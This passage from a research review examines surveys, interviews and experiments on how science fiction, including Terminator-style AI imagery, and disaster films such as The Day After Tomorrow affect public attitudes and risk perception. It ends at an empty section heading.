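For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. They first asked what came to mind at the words "artificial intelligence". Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% mentioned a danger, 9% mentioned a benefit to society, and 11% named something from science fiction. Only 35 people, less than 2% of the sample, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the most common fictional example. Many answers were a single word, so plenty of other respondents may have known the film but thought of something else first.

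Naming a fictional AI was not significantly linked to support for the real technology. Watching science fiction was not significantly linked to support in March either, and it did not significantly predict how people's views changed by the autumn. Following technology news did predict a shift towards support, with a difference of about a third of a point on a five-point scale between those who followed it most and least. News stories at the time presented AI as a benefit more often than as a danger.

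Watching science fiction had no overall link with attitudes to AI, but among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent viewers were more favourable to AI than non-viewers (2.89 against 2.30, on a scale from 0 to 4). The two groups hardly differed among people who never followed such news. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the friendly machines in films seem more believable and the menacing ones exaggerated.

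Talking about technology had the opposite association. Frequent viewers who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for frequent viewers who never did. People may talk more about machines that frighten them, but nobody recorded what these viewers discussed. Both patterns are slight. Together with a third, involving news and conversation, they raised the share of variation in people's views that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

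For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans about films and AI in the spring of 2020. When asked to tick things that AI could do, about half ticked "replace human jobs" and 19% ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to tick the takeover option.

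Whether people found the portrayals realistic made more difference. Among those who thought entertainment showed AI realistically, 24% believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, although the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference in optimism was much larger. Excluding people with no view either way, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI's future, against 64% of those who did not. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to select job losses (54% against 69%).

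One reason may be that people judge each film separately. More than half of those who gave an opinion called *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, but only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films. Respondents most often described the AI in the first three as a mixture of good and bad. Viewers may learn from stories they find believable and disregard the others, which would limit the influence of the *Terminator* films. But it is equally possible that people call a film realistic when it agrees with what they already think.

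*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two-sided pattern in a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. The most frequent viewers of science fiction supported AI art more than people who seldom watched the genre, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also agreed more strongly, by about 0.2 points, that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Hollywood had made no well-known film about image generators, so viewers cannot have taken these views from one. They may have applied to this new case a general expectation that clever machines are impressive and cause trouble.

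### Do films make enthusiasts, or do enthusiasts watch the films?

One explanation for the link between viewing and support is that films show technology working. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, argues that a film can act as a prototype by showing a large audience a device in use and making it look necessary and feasible, even when the plot is a warning. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) was a horror story about virtual reality, but it created enthusiasm for developing the technology. Similarly, a viewer of *Black Mirror* may forget an episode in which uploaded minds are trapped as servants and remember another in which two dead lovers meet again inside a computer.

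The other explanation is self-selection. Someone who has loved machines since childhood will probably watch more science fiction, follow more technology news and like the idea of terraforming, even if the films never changed their opinions. A general liking for new technology could explain both the viewing and the survey answers about terraforming, even though few people feel strongly enough about terraforming to choose films because of it. Viewing and attitudes may also influence each other, as people who enjoy being absorbed in a genre return for more of it.

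Statistical adjustment solves only part of this problem. The survey on mind uploading adjusted for age, sex, education, politics and attention to science news, but did not measure a general liking for technology. Brewer and colleagues came closer in their 2020 panel. They adjusted for how much people relied on technology in daily life and how far they deferred to scientists, and found no overall link with viewing, as one would expect if enthusiasm explained the link in other surveys. However, the gene-editing survey also adjusted for deference to scientists, as well as knowledge of genetics, and its links with risk and benefit remained.

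Following the same people over time also helps show whether viewing affects opinion. If viewing in March predicts a change of opinion by September, the change cannot have caused the viewing. But enthusiasts might have become more positive about AI that year whatever they watched. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign people what to watch.

### Asking people what influenced them

Early in 2023, Santos, Silva and colleagues asked 121 people directly how much science fiction had influenced their views of AI (*A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). On a scale from 1 ("not influenced") to 5 ("extremely influenced"), 113 reported at least some influence, and 16 chose 5. The researchers concluded that the genre has a modest effect on how people perceive AI.

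The sample makes this figure a poor guide to the public. Santos and colleagues recruited first on Reddit, partly in forums for fans of science fiction and AI, and then through their own networks when few people replied. A third of the respondents had doctorates. People who already think science fiction and AI are connected are also the most likely to answer a survey about them.

The second problem, which a better sample would not solve, is that people may not know what influenced them. Some will overlook a film's influence, while others will blame *The Terminator* because they have heard other people do so. The answers also don't show whether the influence made people more hopeful or more worried about AI. Most of the people in this survey who reported an influence could have become more hopeful, and 59% of the whole sample expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. Nader and colleagues'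 question about sources of information has the same weakness, and they acknowledge that their result assumes accurate self-reporting.

### Easy dystopias and vague utopias

Interviewers can compare what people say about their influences with how they talk. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. They held 30 interviews in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and 30 with different students in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. This distinguished what students could picture from what they believed, which surveys seldom do.

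Students easily imagined bad futures, including wars between humans and robots, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing left to do. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a science fiction title as shorthand and relied on the interviewer to know the rest. For example, one student answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!"

More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to imagine than the good one. Students hoped that AI would cure diseases or do dangerous jobs, but most of their descriptions of a good future were short and general. The most common theme was an easier life, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes, so the ideal future looked much like the present with less housework. Hardly anyone cited a film in support of a good future, and the few who did mentioned *Star Wars*, *Elysium* or *Her*.

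Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about success. Popular films offer a plot for disaster, with characters and turning points, but none as familiar for success. They worry that people who cannot picture a good future will find it hard to debate or work towards one. They recommend exercises in which groups describe a future they want and then work out the steps to reach it.

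The gap is clear from the interviews, but its cause is less certain. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, including those that film-makers ignore. Several students made a similar point, saying that films need conflict to attract an audience. An interviewer could separate this explanation from the influence of films by asking the same questions about a technology that few films depict, or in a country with a stronger tradition of friendly robots in fiction.

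### What the students expected

Few of the students thought the future would look like the films. Two called science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and the rest thought it exaggerated something true. One said the films contain "a little bit of truth" but are "terribly amplified". Many placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, and most thought a moderately pleasant future with helpful robots was more achievable.

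This doesn't fit the simplest version of availability, since these students could call a robot war to mind in seconds and still thought it improbable. They recognised the scenario as a film and discounted it. The interviews show that a vivid image is not enough to convince people, but they don't rule out some effect on judged likelihood, because without the films the students might have given the scenario even less thought.

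Vicsek and Pinter note that people may feel no urgency about a danger they believe is two centuries away. A few students even thought better of AI because its portrayal in the films seemed so unfair.

The students' accounts of their own influences were unreliable, and the same problem makes surveys like Santos and colleagues' hard to interpret. Eight of the 60 students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted. This shows that people use these stories in their thinking, whether or not they believe the stories affect them, though mentioning a film doesn't prove that it changed someone's mind.

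Experience with real AI made films less important as a source of ideas. In the first set of interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and their ideas about AI came mainly from science fiction. In the second set, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some concluded from using these systems that the films were exaggerated. Others found the films more plausible, wondering what would follow if a machine could already converse so well. The two sets of interviews involved different people and took place about three years apart, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

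### Frankenstein as an argument and as a joke

British researchers had reached similar conclusions about other technologies long before. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales on genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Scientists and policymakers had complained that fiction was making the public irrational. Hughes and Kitzinger objected that most of the research behind this complaint examined books, films and newspapers rather than audiences.

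Participants named more than 40 books and films. Frankenstein came up in about half of the groups, often as shorthand for scientists who interfere with nature, and especially when people talked about human cloning. But participants also used the story to mock such fears, so a reference to Frankenstein is not necessarily evidence of fear. One woman said the term "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it suggested that "monster carrots are going to chase us down the streets".

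The role of fiction varied with how much else people knew about a technology. Nanotechnology was unfamiliar, and science fiction was often the first, and sometimes the only, thing participants could recall about it. Much of what they recalled was benign, such as the tiny robots that heal an android in *Star Trek* or the miniature submarine that travels through a patient's body in *Fantastic Voyage*. With GM crops and stem cells, people combined fiction with what they had learned from the news. Those who had heard that a technology might bring medical benefits argued against its frightening associations.

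Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that the way news organisations first present a technology, including who is developing it and why, matters more than its image in fiction. Focus groups can't measure the relative strength of two influences, so their conclusion is an interpretation of how people talked. SCARR, the risk research network the project belonged to, says more cautiously that fictional references often serve as "hooks" for social and political concerns, so a person who mentions Frankenstein may be objecting to a company that sells seeds.

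The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had earlier run ten focus groups on cloning. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but the Trust's report suggested that they were using the stories as metaphors rather than applying their plots. According to Vicsek and Pinter, when Kitzinger returned to the question in 2010, she argued that many people interpret science fiction in a sophisticated way, and found that most did not take films about biotechnology as a simple guide to what would happen. Vicsek and Pinter accept this but think it is incomplete, because people who don't believe a bad future will happen may still be unable to describe a good one.

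### Where the surveys and interviews agree

Surveys and interviews both suggest that science fiction does not simply frighten its audience. Heavy viewers are often more favourable to new technology, and most people who cite a film about disaster don't expect the disaster. Mentioning *The Terminator* is also a poor guide to someone's opinion. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, people who named a fictional AI were about as supportive of AI as those who did not, and in the focus groups people on both sides of an argument cited the same monster.

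The studies also find that fiction competes with other sources of ideas. Watching science fiction was associated with support for AI mainly among people who followed technology news, British participants drew on both films and news reports, and Hungarian students relied less on films once they had used AI themselves. Fiction probably has the most influence on topics where people have little other information. This is still the case for AI that escapes human control, but less and less so for everyday AI.

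Surveys link science fiction with support for technology, but Vicsek and Pinter's students found few hopeful stories in it. This difference may come from what the researchers asked for, since describing a good society in detail takes much more imagination than ticking "strongly support". A film can also make a technology exciting without showing a world that people would like to live in.

The interviews reveal another weakness in the surveys. Of the 60 students interviewed, 45 did not like science fiction, but 50 referred to it without prompting. Some had picked up its plots from jokes, internet images or friends. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Most surveys estimate the influence of science fiction by comparing people who watch a lot of it with people who watch little. If the best-known stories reach both groups, that comparison will miss any effect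 the stories have on both.

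## Experiments with stories, film images and science fiction cues

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a story, so each group has a similar number of technology enthusiasts. Any difference in the groups' later answers then comes from either the story or chance. But people in both groups have grown up with films like The Terminator, so an experiment can only measure the effect of one more story on people who have already seen many.

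Researchers have tested material ranging from a two-word phrase to an 89-minute film. The shortest changed people's answers very little, while the longer ones changed some answers but not others.

### Two words and a reminder

In a 2018 paper that they summarised for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter tested whether the phrase "killer robots" frightens the public. They checked whether a representative sample of 1,000 Americans objected more to autonomous weapons under that name. They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, so the first half was reminded of science fiction just before giving their opinions.

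Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first, though only among the most devoted fans.

Nobody assigned people to be fans, so fans' greater opposition is the same kind of evidence as a survey result. The order of the questions was random, so its extra effect on fans is an experimental finding. However, that finding rests on a small part of the sample, and patterns in subgroups are sometimes due to chance. If the effect is real, it suggests that a reminder of films influences only people who have seen many of them.

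Young and Carpenter concluded that the campaigners' language probably does not explain why so many Americans oppose these weapons. When they asked people to give reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. The experiment cannot rule out that films influenced those objections, because a weapon that chooses its own targets may remind people of *The Terminator* whatever it is called.

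### Film villains beside a warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures as well as words. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that Brewer and colleagues also used to study viewing habits. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, then received one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, for sixteen groups of about 120 people each.

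The optimistic text, which the researchers called the "social progress" frame, said that some people think AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". The pessimistic "Pandora's box" text said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both texts and a fourth read neither.

The pictures showed one of the following:

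- the Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri
- two real household robots with mildly human shapes
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films
- nothing, for the comparison group

Participants then rated their support for developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the ratings for a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). The table gives the average score for each text, combining the four sets of pictures.

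| Text | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The optimistic and pessimistic groups differed significantly, by 0.18 points, but neither differed significantly from people who read no extra text. Averaged over the four texts, the pictures made no significant difference, and people who saw Skynet and Ultron supported AI about as much as people who saw Siri or no picture.

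The pictures mattered in combination with the texts. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the optimistic text beside pictures of the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning beside pictures of Skynet and Ultron. This 0.48-point gap is more than twice the gap between the two texts in the table.

The sentence warning that AI could end humanity seems to have lowered support only when it appeared next to pictures of machine villains from films. The four picture groups that read the warning averaged 2.41, and the one that saw the film villains averaged 2.22. The other three must therefore have averaged a little under 2.5, almost the same as people who read neither text.

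Some of the 0.48-point gap is probably due to chance. With sixteen groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest. The two extremes were the pairs in which text and picture matched most closely, which counts in favour of the result. But the texts, pictures and combinations together explained only about 2% of the variation in people's support.

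Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from the pictures alone. Someone who sees Ultron may think of the end of the world or of an enjoyable film, and a sentence about danger makes it clear which association applies. A picture of the Terminator above a calm newspaper article may therefore do less harm than critics fear, but above an alarming article it may strengthen the article's effect.

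The researchers also wondered whether longer texts would have had more effect, but an earlier experiment gives little support to that idea. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave university students whole articles with the same two frames and asked about their emotions, their worry about AI and their opinions of it. The only detectable effect was that the article containing both frames produced stronger positive emotions. Yet when students answered in their own words, they often mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films. They already knew these images, and reading an article about AI did not detectably increase the images' influence on their views.

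### A whole film about a helpful robot

Narrative transportation theory concerns people who become absorbed in a plot, so Appel, Krause and colleagues used a complete film in *Meaning Through Fiction* rather than a sentence that takes seconds to read. They recruited 56 social science students, whose average age was 21, and randomly assigned each to one of two films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), watched by 29 students, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both were little-known science fiction films from the same summer, and the two groups became equally absorbed.

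Afterwards, the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such a robot could do, by one point on a five-point scale. About 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. This is one of the largest and longest-lasting effects in this field, but it concerns understanding rather than approval.

The students were not significantly more willing to use or buy a care robot. Their average was 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. Because there were so few students, the true effect straight after the film could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

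Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robot were more likely to feel that it suited their lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers assigned the films at random, so the film caused the clearer idea. The later steps are only correlations, and some students may have found robots easier to understand because they already liked them. The researchers also acknowledge that a clear idea of a technology could put some people off, which would help explain why willingness barely changed overall.

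The result matters for speculative risks because availability theory says people rely on clear mental pictures when they judge risk. After one evening, students could imagine a machine that most of them had never encountered. If a film about a dangerous machine works equally well, viewers should find its disaster easier to imagine too. But *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about human arrogance and its punishment might have had a more negative effect. They also didn't ask how likely the students thought such robots were.

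Two experiments suggest opposite answers about how much a strange setting weakens a story's effect. In a 2015 experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it. In 2014, David Rapp and colleagues placed the same facts in fantastic and ordinary stories, then gave readers a general knowledge quiz. Readers used facts from both kinds of story, but fewer from the fantastic ones. This is direct evidence that people keep science fiction and fantasy partly separate from what they know about the world.

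### Rebellion in an invented country

People can also learn a moral from a story without believing its events will happen. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction with 971 people, most of them students. In each one, some participants read about 1,700 words from the start of *The Hunger Games* and watched about 18 minutes of scenes from the films. The story is set in a future North America, where the government forces children to fight to the death on television and the heroine inspires a revolt.

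A comparison group in each experiment answered the questions without seeing any of this. The first experiment also had a third group, who read and watched *Divergent*, another story of a young woman in an oppressive society. The second had a group who watched violent scenes from a *Fast & Furious* film, to test whether violence alone could explain the results. In the third experiment, some people read about and watched real anti-government protests in Thailand.

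All participants rated, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), how justifiable various actions would be against a government that people see as unjust. The table combines the three experiments and compares the *Hunger Games* groups with the participants who saw nothing, 550 people in all.

| Action | Saw *The Hunger Games* | Saw nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
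| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story made people more accepting of the violent and destructive actions but not of civil disobedience, which most of them already accepted. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. The difference on cyber-attacks might not pass a stricter test, though the one on armed rebellion would. The story did not reduce trust in politicians, contrary to what many critics of dystopian fiction would have predicted.

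In the third experiment, people who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest at 30, while those who saw the Thai protests rated it at 23, so the fictional uprising was more persuasive than the real one. The film also left people more distressed and more inspired than either the Thai material or the car-chase scenes did. Its professional cast, heroine and script may explain part of the difference.

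Jones and Paris didn't study technology or ask participants whether the United States might come to resemble the country in the story. Their experiments still suggest what fiction about AI could change besides perceived risk. A film about a machine takeover might affect what people think is right to do about AI companies, even if it didn't change how likely they think a takeover is. A survey that measured only perceived risk would miss this effect.

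### One victim or many

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested stories about AI itself. They gave 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia one short story each about a harm, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe how many people were affected. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them so that the two versions matched in length and tone.

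People were more concerned about AI risks after reading either version, and the version about a single victim raised concern more than the one with statistics. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.06 points, which is tiny on any ordinary rating scale. Much of the increase therefore came from reading about an AI harm at all. Some of it may have come from answering the same questions twice, since participants were randomly assigned to one of the two versions and no group went without a story.

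The most compelling version described one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story about a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. Apparently, a harm that has never occurred can still worry people, as long as the story shows it happening to someone.

Readers rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and differences in vividness statistically accounted for nearly all of the extra concern. Feeling that the risk was more controllable accounted for none of it. These results fit the availability and affect theories, but the researchers did not vary vividness separately, so readers may have called a story vivid because it worried them.

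Research on charity appeals and health gives reasons for caution about the effects of stories. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, compared charity appeals about one victim with appeals about many and did not find a difference in effectiveness. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, which combined health experiments, linked statistics more closely with beliefs and attitudes, and stories more closely with intentions. Because a judgment of likelihood is a belief, a story about one victim could worry people more than statistics would but change their estimate of the odds less.

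Extinction is also difficult to present through one victim. A story can follow the last survivor, but single-victim stories leave out the scale of the harm, which is what makes extinction an existential risk.

### Stories written for one reader

Researchers who study messages about AI catastrophe mostly use factual texts rather than fiction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used news headlines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group reads a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to fiction by giving AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid scenario set in the near future. The experts became slightly more likely to say that researchers should be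 concerned about catastrophic risks and slightly less likely to call those risks overstated, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Readers liked a passage on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best.

Researchers can now use AI to write a different story for each participant. In an experiment by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), 1,654 American parents read one of three texts about climate change: a factual report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a similar letter that appeared to come from their own child as an adult. Both letters made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

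This is a strong test, because it would be hard to devise a more personal story about the future. The result also shows that the feelings a story produces can be a misleading measure of its success. If the researchers had stopped after the questions about empathy, they would have reported that letters from the future were effective.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) had more success with a different method. Participants worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. In two studies, one on cuts to science funding and one on satellites, the exercise made the risk feel closer. The AI supplied the structure of an episode, and participants filled it in from their own experience. This resembles Carroll's election experiment more than watching a film, since participants did much of the imagining themselves.

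People already knew more about science funding than about the satellite topic. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and participants' political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in their opinions about it. In their comments, 13.7% of participants in the funding study referred to views they already held, compared with 6.5% in the satellite study. When a story is about an obscure risk, readers have fewer existing opinions that could weaken its influence.

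*The As-If Machine* also qualifies the usual advice to be as concrete as possible. Specific details make a scenario easier to picture, but they also give audiences more to disagree with. Someone who accepts that AI could escape human control may still reject a film in which it does so on a particular date with an army of robots.

### What dozens of experiments show together

A single experiment can produce a large effect by chance, so researchers use meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined studies that compared people who had encountered a story with people who had not. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) did the same with more recent experiments on film, television and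 radio. It covered 77 experimental comparisons, including those of Jones and Paris, with 24,380 participants in total.

| What changed | Braddock and Dillard: correlation with exposure to a story | Rahmani and colleagues: difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The results in the two columns roughly agree, though they are in different units. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. Rahmani and colleagues' average over all outcomes was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 59% of it. Stories made purely for entertainment had almost the same average effect as stories that researchers or charities designed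 to persuade.

Stories therefore do change minds, including what people believe. But most of the experiments concerned health or prejudice, where a film can show viewers something real that they may have misunderstood. A drama about a patient with schizophrenia, for example, corrects its audience's picture of a real condition. Superhuman AI does not exist, so no experiment can show whether a drama about it has made viewers' beliefs more or less accurate. Viewers may also be more willing to dismiss such a drama.

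The average effect was also larger in laboratories (0.32 standard deviations) than in field experiments (0.11), where people encounter a story in more natural conditions. The field estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with zero. Students who must watch a film and then answer questions about it are more attentive than someone who watches it while using a phone.

Researchers have also compared stories with plain information that has the same content. If absorption makes people argue less, stories should be clearly more persuasive. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for stories, though only 14 of their comparisons tested this. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a very small overall effect (a correlation of 0.063), which came from audio and video, not print.

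Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies, almost all on health. Stories had an advantage of 0.17 standard deviations on attitudes immediately afterwards and almost none on beliefs (0.02). Greater absorption was associated with greater persuasion, but it accounted for only about 0.01 of the advantage. Absorption may matter less than the theory predicts, or the questionnaires may measure it badly.

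The greatest strength of films could be the size of their audience, a point Rahmani and colleagues make about entertainment in general. Millions of people who would never read a technical report will choose to watch a film about AI. An experiment that assigns one group to watch a film and another to read a report cannot measure that difference.

### How long the effects last

Most of the experiments on technology measured opinions immediately, though the one using *Robot and Frank* included a follow-up two weeks later. Bingaman and colleagues showed the pictures and asked their questions in the same session, and they suggested that future research examine how long the effect lasts.

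The meta-analyses contain better evidence on delay, though from other subjects. In Rahmani and colleagues' collection, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations immediately and 0.20 when researchers waited more than a day. The two averages did not differ significantly, but they came from different studies, so they don't show how an effect changes in the same people. When researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, they almost always found that the effect declined, even when some of it survived for over a year.

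Oschatz and Marker found that stories kept their small advantage over plain information for up to 180 days. That gap could have lasted even if both kinds of message lost much of their effect, as long as they faded at the same rate. After a delay, fiction had a smaller advantage than true stories (0.08 standard deviations, not quite statistically significant, compared with 0.11), though few studies contributed to either figure.

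Appel and Richter (2007) reported that fiction's effects on readers' beliefs can also grow over time, perhaps because readers forget that a claim came from a story and so stop discounting it. This may happen less often with science fiction, whose source is easier to remember.

A test given immediately after a film could therefore overestimate the film's lasting effect if viewers' fear fades within days. It could also underestimate that effect if viewers come to accept an idea from the film only after they forget where they got it.

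### Worry without an estimate

Most of the experiments on technology measured support, intentions or concern rather than how likely people thought a disaster was. Young and Carpenter asked about opposition to weapons, Bingaman and colleagues about support for AI, and Ward and colleagues about concern. A person can want to ban AI after seeing a picture of Skynet because the picture is unpleasant, because a ban seems prudent or because disaster now seems more probable, and researchers couldn't tell which from the person's answer about a ban.

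Kestin and Soares ran one of the few studies to ask for a probability. Among the people they questioned at the Harvard talk, the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. The study used no fiction, random assignment or comparison audience, and two hours of argument are not comparable with a picture of Ultron. But it shows that people will give such estimates and revise them within an evening, so there is no practical reason to leave the question out of an experiment with films.

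Brief exposure is a harder limitation to overcome. Cultivation theory concerns years of viewing, so a null result from one picture neither supports nor refutes it. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose a more ambitious approach, in which participants spend time in a simulated future and researchers vary the technology in it. People could, for example, live and work with a convincing imitation of a machine that nobody has built. Rahwan and colleagues admit that many scientists avoid such work because they doubt its validity. Participants know that they can leave, and they may react differently to a simulation than to the real thing.

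A simpler experiment would fill much of the gap. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to watch either a film about dangerous AI or an equally gripping film about something else, then ask them that night and a month later how worried they were and how probable they thought the danger was. Appel and colleagues have shown that the method works with a friendly robot. It would be hard, though, to find adults who have not already seen films about dangerous robots.

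## What disaster films did to the views of people who saw them

Researchers can also study a film's audience at the cinema by questioning people before and after they watch it. The results are less conclusive than those of an experiment because researchers don't assign people to see the film. But these viewers have bought tickets and are watching for pleasure, and there are far more of them than a psychology department can recruit.

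The best-studied case is *The Day After Tomorrow*, which opened in about 80 countries at the end of May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean current that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. Within days, giant hailstones fall on Tokyo, tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a wave floods Manhattan, and an ice age begins across the northern hemisphere. The American vice president dismisses a climate scientist's warnings, and the scientist later sets out through the snow to rescue his son.

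Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz compared the claims in *The Day After Tomorrow* with the science of the time in *Double Impact* (2004). They accepted that warming might shut down the North Atlantic current, though scientists disagreed about this. They considered a new ice age very improbable or simply false, and the film's sudden temperature drops of 150°F (about 83°C) false. The film therefore attached a speculative disaster to a real problem. Before its release, many campaigners hoped it would win support for their cause, while many climate scientists feared it would trivialise climate change and lead the public to dismiss it.

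### Norwich: more concern, lower expectations

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey at a cinema in Norwich, England, over eight days in June 2004. 404 people filled in the first half of a questionnaire just after buying tickets, and 306 returned the second half after the film. Five of those had answers missing, so the results describe 301 people. About a quarter of those who started dropped out, and they may have been those who cared least about the film or the subject.

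Only 5% of the viewers had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. The interviewers said they were from the University of East Anglia but did not mention its climate research centre, and they asked about climate change alongside AIDS, terrorism, poverty and other problems. These precautions made it harder for people to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

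Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. Concern also rose significantly about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which have nothing to do with the plot, but not about terrorism, AIDS, poverty or genetically modified crops. Viewers seem to have come away with a general unease about the environment, which fits the affect heuristic better than the idea that they learned something about ocean currents.

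Although concern rose, people's average estimate of the chance that they would experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"). Both changes were small but statistically significant.

Lowe and colleagues summarise the drop as a fall in belief in extreme events, but the question they asked before and after the film was about experiencing climate change. They asked about the sudden change shown in the film only afterwards, when the average answer was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale. Without an earlier answer to compare, we don't know whether the film changed viewers' opinions on this. The averages also don't show that anyone became both more concerned and more doubtful, since the two changes could have happened in different viewers.

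A month later, eleven of the viewers joined three discussion groups, and most of them dismissed the film's events outright. "How can you freeze the world in a day?" one asked. Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if viewers had known how scientific it was. Several said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC. The American landmarks made the disaster feel distant to some. One man said a zombie film had also left him wondering for a month how he would survive.

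These comments fit the idea that people discount a danger when they recognise it as fiction, but they also show the limits of discounting. The viewers knew that the film exaggerated, but not by how much, so they couldn't separate the fiction from the rest. Some concluded that they couldn't rule anything out.

Immediately after the film, 44% of the 301 viewers said they would try to do more about climate change, and fewer than 5% saw no point in doing anything. Lowe and colleagues give no matching figures from before the film, so these answers don't show whether it changed people's intentions. In the discussion groups, the most common action people reported was recycling more. One participant was worried shortly after the film but said such feelings fade once ordinary life resumes.

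### Six German cities

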